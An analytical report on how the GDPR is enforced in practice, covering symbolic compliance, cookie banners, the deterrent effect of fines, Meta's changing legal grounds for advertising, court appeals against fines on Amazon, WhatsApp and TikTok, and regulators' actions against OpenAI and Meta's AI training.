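A firm complies symbolically when it adopts the visible signs of obeying a law, such as policies, forms and training, but leaves its underlying conduct much as it was. Applying this idea to privacy, the American legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that paperwork often replaces actual protection, and that regulators and courts may come to accept the paperwork as protection. Accountability is the GDPR principle most vulnerable to symbolic compliance because it requires firms to produce documents. Waldman's evidence comes largely from interviews in and around the technology industry, so it is better evidence of how symbolic compliance happens than of how common it is.

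*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nouwens and colleagues on the top 10,000 websites, which found that only 15% of consent banners met the GDPR's minimum requirements. Dimova and colleagues also replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries and found 2,479 that displayed a banner throughout September 2018 to September 2024. The share of these with a button for refusing cookies rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The method missed almost half of the banners found by hand, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

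More than two-thirds of the sites therefore still had no such button after six years. Many had bought their banner from a supplier, but buying one did not guarantee compliance. In 2024, 55% of sites using one popular product, Cookiebot, let visitors refuse, compared with 13% of those using another, Cookies Consent, and 27% of sites that had built their own. Suppliers let site owners change the settings, and Dimova and colleagues conclude that the owners made most of the improvements while the suppliers did little in response to regulators.

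These banners are little evidence of how firms respond to the principles, because firms display them to comply with a specific rule. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, requires consent before a site stores non-essential cookies, and the GDPR defines valid consent. A missing button is also among the easiest breaches to detect. Symbolic compliance evidently occurs under specific, easily checked rules as well as under open-ended duties.

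### Do fines deter?

A French case provides the best evidence that punishing one firm changes what others do. The CNIL fined Google €100 million over cookies in December 2020. A year later it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. It gave both companies three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022 Google announced a new banner, which it introduced across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. The first fine did not prevent a second cookie breach by Google, but the second fine and the order led it to change its product well beyond France.

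Other French websites also added reject buttons. Dimova and colleagues measured a 16% increase in sites with one by March 2022 and a further 22% by September. They saw no such jump when the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in 2021. The fines are therefore a likely cause, although the French sample contained only 81 sites and noyb was running a campaign of complaints about banners around the same time. One of the researchers, Vincent Toubiana, works for the CNIL.

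Across 23 countries, the share of sites with a reject button was more strongly correlated with whether the authority had published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cookie cases (0.42), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 61%, with 15 cases and no recorded fine. Slovakia reached 43% with no cases or guidance. Countries that care more about privacy may both publish more guidance and have more careful websites, so these correlations do not establish that guidance works better than fines.

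A credible threat of a formal complaint may be enough to make firms comply. In May 2021 noyb targeted 500 websites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, and wrote to the owners before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% had fixed the problems, which is more websites than most authorities have changed in three months.

Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports an experiment in which researchers visited 525 globally popular sites from computers in ten countries. Visitors in the EU encountered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers on the same sites. The title's claim about enforcement goes further than the experiment supports. The study, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), used Germany and Spain to represent the EU and describes both as countries with very active regulators. Without an EU country where the regulator is passive, it cannot separate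 the effect of enforcement from that of the law.

In *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues examined 25 announcements of fines and found that share prices fell by about 1%, which usually cost shareholders far more than the fine. This gives managers a reason to avoid fines but does not prove that they changed anything. Firms can also appeal, so the threat of immediate payment is weaker than the headline totals suggest. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* reported in 2025 that Ireland had collected only about €20 million of more than €4 billion in fines.

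The size of the maximum fine may also affect how firms respond. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share. They suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks a large fine to serve a small market.

### Meta and personalised advertising

Meta responded to repeated enforcement over almost eight years by changing the legal ground for its advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on three grounds in turn, and did not always change the product when it changed the ground.

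| Date of change | What authorities and courts had done | What Meta did | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The GDPR took effect | Treated personalised advertising as part of its contract with users, with no opt-out | – |
| April 2023 | The DPC rejected the contract argument in January and gave Meta three months to comply | Claimed legitimate interests and let users object through a form | 58 |
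| November 2023 | The EU Court of Justice ruled against Meta's position in July. Norway's authority banned the practice locally, and in October the EDPB ordered a ban across Europe | Asked for consent, and charged users who refused from €9.99 a month for a version without adverts | 7 |
| November 2024 | The EDPB said in April that large platforms could rarely obtain valid consent this way, and the European Commission objected in July | Cut the price and added a free version with less personalised adverts | 12 |
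| January 2026 | The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 and warned of daily fines in June | Was due to introduce a new choice between fully personalised adverts and sharing less data | 14 |

In April 2023, after fines and almost five years of proceedings, Meta met the DPC's deadline by changing the legal ground for its advertising to legitimate interests. This was almost entirely a paperwork change. Meta added an objection form, but personalised adverts remained the default for anyone who did not find it and fill it in. The order had required Meta to find a valid legal ground, which it could attempt without redesigning anything.

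Meta moved to consent much faster. On 4 July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a German competition case that Meta could not generally rely on legitimate interests for this advertising. Ten days later Norway's authority used an emergency power to ban it in Norway for three months. Meta announced on 1 August that it would ask for consent, shortly before the Norwegian authority began fining it about €90,000 a day. The judgment was probably the main cause, but the ban kept Meta from spending years contesting what the judgment implied.

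"Pay or consent" gave users a choice for the first time, but at a price few were likely to pay. The next changes came mainly under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the Commission enforces against the largest platforms. Verdict reports that the Commission found that Meta had breached its DMA obligation to offer an alternative that uses less personal data. Meta had introduced a free version with less personalised adverts in November 2024, but the Commission still ruled against it, according to Thurrott's *Meta to Offer New Ad Preferences in the EU*.

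In June, the Commission warned Meta of possible daily fines, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Meta to offer choices on personal Facebook and Instagram ads* (2025). In December, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced Meta's new ad options and called them the first such choice on its social networks, so the Commission evidently did not count the 2024 version as an effective choice. It planned to collect evidence on how many people used the new version.

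Meta responded mainly to specific duties. Authorities challenged it under Article 6 of the GDPR and then under a DMA obligation that describes the alternative a platform must offer. The EDPB's 2022 finding of unfairness led to no identifiable change in the product. The EDPB had criticised the absence of an alternative, but only the DMA, a more specific law, required Meta to offer one.

### Officers, withheld products and the choice of country

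Compliance also created a good deal of administrative work. Article 37 requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and Article 35 requires a written assessment before high-risk processing. In surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues, the average cost of compliance ranged from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones, and labour made up between a fifth and a half of it. These figures measure what firms spent, which may have little to do with how much better they treated people's data.

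Some firms withdrew from Europe or dropped products instead. Some websites outside the EU blocked European visitors in 2018 (Schmitt, 2022). Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built. More than a third said they lacked knowledge of the regulation's details. One developer had withdrawn several small apps to reduce risk, blaming an uncertain and opaque legal situation. This is Black's interpretive risk, and a very small firm facing it may find it cheaper to give up a product than to find out whether it is lawful.

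Large companies have delayed products in Europe too, but the GDPR is not always the reason. Meta released Threads, its rival to Twitter, in Britain in July 2023 but not in the EU until December. Britain had kept almost the same data protection rules after leaving the EU, so the EU's Digital Markets Act, which does not apply in Britain, is a more likely explanation.

A company can also influence which authority will supervise it. Google had no lead authority when the CNIL fined it in January 2019, but by February 2020 Ireland was leading the inquiry into its location data. Companies have reasons to choose Ireland other than its regulator, including tax, and many arrived before the GDPR existed. No study seems to separate these motives. A company that moves to Ireland for gentler treatment may get a slower inquiry, but Irish fines have been the largest in Europe.

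### What compliance cost

The most alarming estimates of the GDPR's harm come from Janßen and colleagues, who analysed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by 47%. Using an economic model, they estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32%, because some of the apps developers never launched would have become popular.

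Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of those apps itself. Google had begun to purge outdated and poor-quality apps, and the number on its store started to fall sharply almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and thought the timing did not fit, but they had no control group to rule them out. The Oxford objection makes the one-third figure unreliable. The developers' own answers are better evidence that the GDPR led to some removals, but they cannot show how many, because they do not include developers who had left the business.

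The evidence on competition is firmer, but the effect was mostly brief. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among website vendors rose by 17% in the week after the GDPR took effect, as sites dropped small vendors and kept Google and Facebook. Concentration returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where it remained 6.3% higher. The drop in traffic seems to have lasted longer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) estimates that website visits were about 5% lower after three months and 10% lower after eighteen, with smaller losses for the largest sites.

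The cost to most firms was modest. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the 22% rise in the cost of data increased total production costs by 0.1% to 0.6%, because data are a small part of what firms pay for. That came to €18.1 billion a year across the industries they studied. The estimate excludes the benefits of privacy and any effect on innovation.

Views on how serious these costs are depend partly on the source. *Unlocking growth*, a report by Decarolis and Firullo published with the law firm Clifford Chance, draws on interviews with businesses and places the costs within a wider concern about European competitiveness. Participants at a conference organised by the CNIL and the French Treasury were less concerned. According to the CNIL's summary of *GDPR: What Economic Impact?* (2025), they saw no substantial and lasting harm to the market. Compliance costs are much easier to measure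 than the benefits of preventing data misuse, and one participant warned that economists tend to study whatever is easiest to measure.

In nearly all of this research, the effects varied with firm size. Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised the cost of data less for larger firms. They also point out that firms must work out for themselves which protective measures are "appropriate", and a company with its own legal department can spread that expense over far more customers than a developer with a handful of apps.

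## How do the fines fare in court?

A large legal department helps a company fight fines as well as comply. The Data Protection Commission's official list, *Fines*, shows that by April 2026 firms were appealing against all but one of the Irish fines above €1 million. In the biggest cases so far, courts have mostly agreed with the authorities that the firm broke the law. When courts have overturned a fine, it has usually been because the authority skipped a required step or was the wrong authority to decide the case.

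### The Amazon case

Three days after the GDPR took effect, the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net complained about how Amazon used personal data to target adverts. Amazon's main European establishment is in Luxembourg, so that country's authority, the CNPD, led the case and opened an investigation in April 2019. In July 2021 the CNPD decided that Amazon could not rely on "legitimate interests" for this advertising. It also found that Amazon had informed people badly and violated several of their rights, including the rights to see and erase their data. It fined the company €746 million and ordered it to change its practices, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay.

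Amazon sued in October 2021, and in December a judge suspended the corrective measures. The Administrative Tribunal rejected Amazon's appeal in March 2025, according to the CNPD (2025). Amazon then appealed to the higher Administrative Court, which on 12 March 2026 confirmed most of the violations but annulled the fine and sent the case back to the CNPD. PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) goes through the judgment ground by ground.

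The first problem was that the CNPD had treated negligence only as a factor in the size of a fine, not as a condition for imposing one. The Court of Justice ruled that a fine requires fault in December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision. But the Court's interpretation of a law applies from the date the law took effect, so the requirement already bound the CNPD in 2021.

At a hearing in January 2026, the CNPD conceded that it had never carried out the analysis. Its decision had accepted that Amazon did not break the law intentionally and that the company had assessed its own compliance in good faith. The Administrative Court refused to carry out the analysis itself, because Amazon would then have lost its right to have a first court examine the question.

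The second problem, proportionality, would have been enough on its own to annul the fine. The GDPR lets an authority choose among warnings, reprimands, orders, bans and fines. In *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), the Court of Justice held that an authority does not have to fine a firm for every breach and must choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The CNPD had considered how much to fine Amazon but not whether a milder measure would do, and it told the court that fines were "the rule". The judges objected to this failure to consider alternatives but did not say that a fine was the wrong choice.

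Amazon also won a smaller point on procedure. The court excluded the CNPD's separate finding that Amazon had breached Article 21, which gives people the right to object to the use of their data, because Amazon had had no chance to answer it. During the investigation, the CNPD had discussed Amazon's opt-out only as part of the argument about legitimate interests, so Amazon first learned of the separate charge from the final decision. The CNPD may raise the charge again if it follows the proper steps.

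Both sides claimed success. Amazon said that the court had "recognised our position", as Chronicle.lu reports, although the judgment confirmed breaches of seven articles. The CNPD (2026) said that its main action had "borne fruit", since Amazon now complied. Amazon had by then switched from relying on legitimate interests to asking for consent. The CNPD's order was probably only part of the reason for the switch, because it was suspended during the appeals, and in July 2023 the Court of Justice had rejected Meta's similar reliance on legitimate interests.

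Amazon's switch to consent also counted against it when the court asked whether a less intrusive method would have worked as well. Amazon had argued that consent would leave it with less data for targeting. The judges replied that Amazon had not claimed its advertising worked less well after the switch. This reasoning is a little hard on firms that improve their practices, because the improvement becomes evidence that the old practice was unnecessary.

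The CNPD is now preparing a new decision with the EU's 26 other national authorities. Its president, Tine Larsen, told RTL Lëtzebuerg in August that it was examining whether Amazon acted negligently or intentionally and whether the measures were proportionate (*No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof*, 2026). She said it was too early to give a date or an outcome. Amazon has changed its practices, but more than eight years after the complaint it owes no fine.

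Other authorities can avoid the CNPD's mistake by properly analysing negligence and the alternatives in each decision, so this ground should become rarer. Older fines are more exposed, and about 70% by value of the Irish fines under appeal in April 2026 predate the December 2023 rulings. Those fines are at risk on this ground only if the Irish authority also failed to assess fault.

### Who can sue, and where

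A firm could always contest a cross-border decision by suing the lead authority in a national court. Until February 2026, it was unclear whether the firm could also sue the EDPB over the binding decision on which that decision was based.

After the EDPB forced Ireland's DPC to raise WhatsApp's transparency fine to €225 million, WhatsApp challenged the EDPB's decision in the EU's General Court. The court dismissed the case without examining its merits. Business Recorder explains that the court found WhatsApp had no standing because the EDPB had addressed its decision to the Irish authority, not the company. On that view, WhatsApp had to sue in Ireland and persuade an Irish judge to refer its complaints about the EDPB to the Court of Justice, since national courts cannot annul an EU body's decision.

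The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*. Under the EU treaties, a company may challenge a decision addressed to someone else if the decision directly concerns it. The EDPB's decision directly concerned WhatsApp because it changed the company's legal position and left the authorities no discretion over how to carry it out. The Court sent the case back to the General Court, which must now decide whether the EDPB was right. WhatsApp can therefore have its challenge heard, but it has not yet won on transparency or the fine.

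A firm in WhatsApp's position can now challenge the EDPB's reasoning in Luxembourg and the national authority's decision at home. It may have to do both because, according to Recital 143 of the GDPR, a firm that could have sued the EDPB directly but missed the two-month deadline cannot normally ask a national court to question the EDPB's decision later. LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026) reports that similar actions by Meta and TikTok had been stuck before the EU courts, and the ruling may allow them to proceed.

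The largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion against Meta for transferring data to the United States, also followed a binding EDPB decision. Meta appealed, and the case was still open in the Irish courts three years after the fine, according to PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026). The vagueness of the GDPR's principles cannot explain the delay, because the fine rests on its specific rules about sending data abroad.

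TikTok's appeal over its transfers to China moved much faster. In April 2025 the DPC fined it €530 million, €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for poor transparency, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. TikTok went to the High Court in May, obtained a conditional stay of the order in November, and had a ruling within about thirteen months of its first filing. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld both TikTok's liability and the whole fine, but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension order. The court's objection to the order was procedural, according to *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (The News International, 2026).

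One probable reason for the difference in speed is that the EDPB had issued no binding decision in the TikTok transfer case, so no parallel dispute was pending in the EU courts. The result was also the reverse of Amazon's. TikTok lost on the fine but gained time to comply with the order, and that time may matter more to a company whose engineers in China need access to its data.

Even the preliminary issues in a court challenge can take years to resolve. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024. By 2026, Ireland's Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal on preliminary issues in the company's challenge (*Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, The Irish Times, 2026).

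### Why fines fall, shrink or survive

In December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, cut the fine for monitoring workers in Amazon's French warehouses from €32 million to €15 million. PPC Land attributes the reduction to the court's analysis of necessity and negligence. Luxembourg's case was weak on the same two points, but the court there returned the whole question to the authority, while the French court set a new amount itself. Whether a regulator loses half of its fine or all of it can therefore depend on whether judges are willing to set a new amount themselves.

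In March 2026 the Conseil d'État upheld another large fine, the €40 million that the CNIL had imposed on Criteo, an advertising technology company. In Denmark, an appeal court raised ILVA's fine after the Court of Justice's ruling on group turnover.

| Ground | Case | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | OpenAI, Italy | A Rome court annulled the €15 million fine because Ireland had become the lead authority |
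| Competence | Clearview AI, Britain | A tribunal cancelled the £7.55 million fine, a higher one reversed that ruling, and Clearview appealed |
| Fault and proportionality | Amazon, Luxembourg | The Administrative Court annulled the €746 million fine and confirmed most of the breaches |
| Necessity and fault | Amazon warehouses, France | The Conseil d'État cut the fine from €32 million to €15 million |
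| Procedure | Amazon, Luxembourg | The Administrative Court excluded the finding on the right to object |
| Procedure | TikTok, Ireland | The High Court upheld the €530 million fine but told the DPC to reconsider its order |
| Reading of the law | ILVA, Denmark | The fine rose from 100,000 kroner to about 1.5 million |
| No ground succeeded | Criteo, France | The Conseil d'État upheld the €40 million fine |

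The effects of a ruling depend on its grounds. A ruling on the authority's competence may not address the firm's conduct, in which case other firms learn nothing from it about what the law requires. When a fine fails for lack of a fault analysis, the finding of a breach can survive and the authority can try again. A ruling on the meaning of the law affects later cases and can increase a fine, as in ILVA.

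A first ruling is a poor guide to the final one. Higher courts reversed lower ones in the Amazon case in Luxembourg, the ILVA case, the Clearview case and the case on WhatsApp's right to sue. Two of those reversals helped the company and two helped the authority.

### Has a court found a principle too vague?

None of these courts annulled a fine because a GDPR principle was too vague to enforce. A national court may have done so unnoticed in a smaller case, since thousands of fines get little attention, but no major fine has been overturned for this reason. The large annulments are also a limited test of whether the principles hold up in court. The Rome court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the breaches confirmed in Luxembourg were of specific articles. One of these, on legal grounds, does include an open-ended balancing of a firm's interests against people's rights,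 and the judges applied it without difficulty.

Firms could still argue that the GDPR's principles are too vague to justify a fine. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone for conduct that was not an offence at the time. The Court of Justice has concluded from this, and from the wider principle of legal certainty, that a law must define offences and penalties clearly enough for people to foresee what could get them punished. It has applied this reasoning to fines on companies, especially in competition law.

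In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that a law can be foreseeable even if a firm needs legal advice to understand it. Foreseeability depends on the law's wording, the field it covers, and the number and status of those it applies to. The Court expects professionals to take special care in judging the risks of what they do. But a court may not punish a firm under a new interpretation that the firm could not reasonably have foreseen.

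A broadly worded duty can therefore support a penalty if court rulings have made it clearer. National constitutional courts apply similar reasoning even to crimes. In February 2026 the Czech Constitutional Court upheld a new offence of unlawful activity on behalf of a foreign power. *Aperçu des mois de février et mars 2026* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of national rulings, reports that the Czech court accepted general wording as long as case law makes it precise and people can tell which acts are punishable.

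This approach is hardest on the first firm that an authority punishes under a new reading, because that firm has no case law to go by. If the DPC had fined Meta for unfairness alone in 2023, Meta could reasonably have argued that the penalty was unforeseeable, since almost nobody had explained what fairness added to transparency. That argument would be much weaker today because the EDPB has published its reading. A firm that sets no limit on the data it keeps would struggle to make the same argument about data minimisation, whenever it was fined.

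The fault requirement also gives judges a less drastic way to deal with vagueness. If a firm could not have known that its conduct broke a principle, it was not negligent, and the court can annul that one fine without striking down the principle. A ruling that "fairly" is too vague to justify a fine would prevent every authority in Europe from imposing fines under that word.

Amazon's case may soon test how far this protection goes. PPC Land reports that the CNPD must decide whether Amazon was negligent based on the law and practice of the time, starting in April 2019. Amazon can point out that the Court of Justice did not rule against Meta's similar advertising until 2023 and that the EDPB has yet to finish its guidelines on legitimate interests. The CNPD can answer that European authorities had published an opinion on this legal ground in 2014, under the previous law, and that a company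 of Amazon's size could afford good advice. Amazon's good faith will help, but a firm can be negligent without realising that it is breaking the law.

### Annulled, contested and collected

Press reports often repeat that courts have annulled, or firms are contesting, €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines. The €2.8 billion figure comes from Alliance Risk, a cyber risk consultancy. According to PPC Land's account of the analysis, it combines €761 million in annulled fines against Amazon and OpenAI with €2.09 billion in four Irish fines under appeal. Three of those four are against Meta, for €1.2 billion, €265 million and €91 million, and the fourth is against TikTok, for €530 million. The €7.1 billion covers all fines that European authorities had announced since May 2018, and matches DLA Piper's total for January 2026.

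That count is far too low. The Irish authority's own list, last updated on 20 April 2026, shows about €4.02 billion in fines under appeal, almost twice the amount that Alliance Risk counted. Adding the €761 million in annulled fines brings the total to €4.78 billion, or about two-thirds of €7.1 billion, before including any appeals outside Ireland. But "annulled or contested" combines fines that have failed with fines that may survive. For example, the Irish High Court upheld the TikTok fine about a month after Alliance Risk published its analysis.

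The second popular figure is that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines. According to PPC Land, noyb cites this as evidence that the DPC does not really enforce the GDPR against large American technology companies. The figure matches official data reported by The Journal (2024), which showed that Ireland had collected €19.9 million of the €3.26 billion it imposed between 2020 and October 2024. That data covers every Irish fine, including those on councils, a university and a credit union. The share is even lower for large technology platforms alone, according to the April 2026 list.

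| What the figure measures | Amount | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines annulled in March 2026 (Amazon and OpenAI) | €761 million | €7.1 billion, all fines announced in Europe | 11% |
| Annulled or contested, as Alliance Risk counted them | €2.85 billion | €7.1 billion | 40% |
| Annulled, or under appeal in Ireland | €4.78 billion | €7.1 billion | 67% |
| Irish fines under appeal, April 2026 | €4.02 billion | €4.04 billion, all Irish fines | 99.5% |
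| Irish fines collected, October 2024 | €19.9 million | €3.26 billion, all Irish fines since 2020 | 0.6% |
| Irish fines collected, April 2026 | €20.1 million | €4.04 billion | 0.5% |
| Irish fines on large platforms collected, April 2026 | €17.5 million | €4.03 billion, fines on those platforms | 0.4% |

Unpaid fines may still be collected. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and the DPC must apply for that confirmation even if the firm does not appeal. The DPC cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending. Once a court has confirmed the fine, the DPC sends a payment notice and the firm has 28 days to pay. The money then goes to the Irish state.

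The DPC has collected almost every fine it could. In April 2026, 23 of its fines were not under appeal, and it had collected 21 of them. No court had yet confirmed the other two, which were worth €127,500 together. One €17 million fine on Meta made up 85% of the money collected, and more than half of the rest came from Bank of Ireland and Twitter. Ireland's budget watchdog, the Fiscal Council, treats the large fines as money that may still arrive. Its *Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024) listed nearly €3 billion of them, with the status of each appeal.

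Some fines elsewhere may never be collected, as with Clearview, which has no European establishment from which authorities could collect. Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn have large businesses in Ireland and would find it much harder to refuse to pay, but they keep the use of the money while they appeal. At 3% interest, €1.2 billion earns €36 million a year. Unless a court adds interest to the fine, that could cover much of Meta's legal costs even if it eventually loses.

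## How have the principles been applied to AI developers?

Courts have had little chance to test the GDPR's principles against AI developers, because authorities have finished few cases against them. After ChatGPT became popular in early 2023, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states began investigating it, and the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a representative of one authority said its decision on OpenAI was ready. But by March 2026 only Italy's Garante had published a decision, and a court annulled it that month. Emergency orders and negotiation have achieved more, changing several AI products within weeks or months.

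### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. At most 440 of the people affected were in Italy, but the Garante used the leak to examine the whole service. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

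Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts the grounds for the order, most of which concerned GDPR principles. The grounds were that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, produced false statements about people and did not check users' ages. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. The table groups the main ones.

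| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the training to users and non-users, and show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Published a notice and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | 30 April | Provided online forms |
| Correct false statements about people or, if that was technically impossible, erase their data | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, but said that it was still researching correction |
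| Stop relying on a contract to justify training on users' data | 30 April | Switched to legitimate interests |
| Ask users' ages | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and refused those under 13 |
| Introduce real age verification | 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, on 29 September |
| Run an information campaign in all the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought adverts in two papers without agreeing the content |

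ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, about four weeks after the ban. The Garante had turned broad principles into a list of specific rules, so OpenAI no longer had to guess what "transparency" meant for a language model. OpenAI also had a strong reason to comply quickly, because each day of delay kept it out of the Italian market, whereas a firm contesting a fine gains from delay.

The changes were real but uneven. OpenAI maintained that users had been able to opt out of training since the launch, so the clearest gain was for non-users, who had no way to object until the Garante intervened. The first age check relied on users telling the truth about their age. The chatbot's false statements were harder to fix. OpenAI later said that it corrected them through further training where possible, and otherwise filtered them out of its answers.

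### The €15 million fine

The Garante kept investigating after it suspended the ban. It notified OpenAI of formal charges on 26 January 2024, decided on 2 November to fine the company €15 million, and announced the fine in December. The fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023.

Only €9 million of the Garante's fine against OpenAI was for breaching the principles and related duties on transparency, legal grounds and age checks. Another €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, was for failing to follow a precise order to run an information campaign. The remaining €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of the data leak. OpenAI had reported the leak within 72 hours, but to an authority that was not competent to receive the report.

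On accountability, the case resembled the Greek case against PwC. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but did not begin documenting why it could rely on legitimate interests until 11 January 2023. The Garante concluded that the company could not show that it had chosen a legal ground before it started using people's data. OpenAI answered that it had released a research preview, had fewer than 400 staff and had not planned for a major consumer service. The Garante took this as proof of negligence, because a company has to comply before it processes personal data, whether or not the product later succeeds.

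OpenAI could have foreseen that finding as easily as Samaritaine could have foreseen its own. But when the Garante set the fine, it summarised the breach as a failure to prove that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis earlier. It did not decide whether legitimate interests can justify training on data scraped from the web, or whether false statements about people breached the accuracy principle. It considered the accuracy problem ongoing and referred it to Ireland's DPC. Even if the fine had survived, other developers would have learned more about preparing their paperwork before a launch than about what training is lawful.

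### Why the Court of Rome annulled it

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. The company incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, which brought the company under the one-stop-shop and made the DPC its lead authority. The Garante continued to pursue the breaches it considered complete by then and transferred only the one it considered ongoing.

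The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that Italy no longer had competence, and did not examine the other nine. The reasoning, which became public on 28 May according to PPC Land (2026), therefore contains no ruling on ChatGPT's training, its privacy notice or the size of the fine.

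The judge relied heavily on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that establish themselves in the EU while an authority is investigating them. Under the opinion, the authority must transfer any pending case to the new lead authority, and only a final decision permanently settles which authority is competent. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the questions before it "mainly" concerned them. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". Continuing breaches are more likely to still be under investigation when a company establishes itself in the EU.

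The judge also objected to the Garante's distinction on practical grounds. Whether a breach has ended is part of the merits, so a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could hear the case. A company accused of several breaches could also face different authorities for different breaches, as OpenAI did. Other countries' authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

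On this reasoning, the Garante would have avoided the objection about Ireland's new role if it had issued its final decision before 15 February 2024. It had sent OpenAI the formal charges only 20 days before that date.

### Can anyone still punish the launch?

Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could hear it. A lead authority's competence comes from a company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no recognised establishment anywhere in the EU during the launch. The data leak is the clearest example because, as PPC Land points out, the 72-hour deadline for reporting it expired before OpenAI had incorporated its Irish company. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority can now punish breaches that ended before February 2024.

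They illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer with no EU establishment, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek set up an EU subsidiary and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would end under the Rome judgment, and the new lead authority might have no power over the earlier conduct.

There are also good arguments for the court's reading. It gives everyone a date they can check, and it follows the EDPB's instruction to transfer "any" pending proceeding. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by an Italian law firm, expects the DPC to take up the allegations and describes the file as merely transferred. The EDPB's opinion also allows a new lead authority to use evidence gathered by the first, so the DPC would not have to start again.

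The text of the 2019 opinion seems to favour the judge, but nobody has tested the assumption that Ireland can continue the case. If the DPC fined OpenAI over the launch, the company could argue that Ireland had no competence either. The escape that Christakis and Monga describe also has a drawback for the developer, because the subsidiary must be genuine and gives regulators a company they can enforce against. Clearview has avoided paying its fines partly by having no such presence. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to escape, because it incorporated the subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, although recognition took almost another year.

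When PPC Land discussed the judgment in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. It seems not to have done so. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment of 18 March 2026, though such timelines can miss a filing. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU Court of Justice should settle the question, which would require a national court to refer it.

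### Stopping training without a fine

In 2024, the DPC twice stopped AI training on social media posts without imposing a fine. Meta had planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across the EU, but agreed to pause in June 2024 after lengthy talks with the DPC. During the pause, the DPC requested the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models.

Meta resumed its plan in May 2025 after a pause of almost a year. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that it had added clearer notices, better ways to object, technical measures to remove identifying details and filters on what the models produce. The Forum's commentator thinks the new conditions bore little resemblance to the original proposal. That is a little generous, because the DPC secured a delay and safeguards but Meta kept the central part of its plan, which was to train on people's public posts unless they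 objected.

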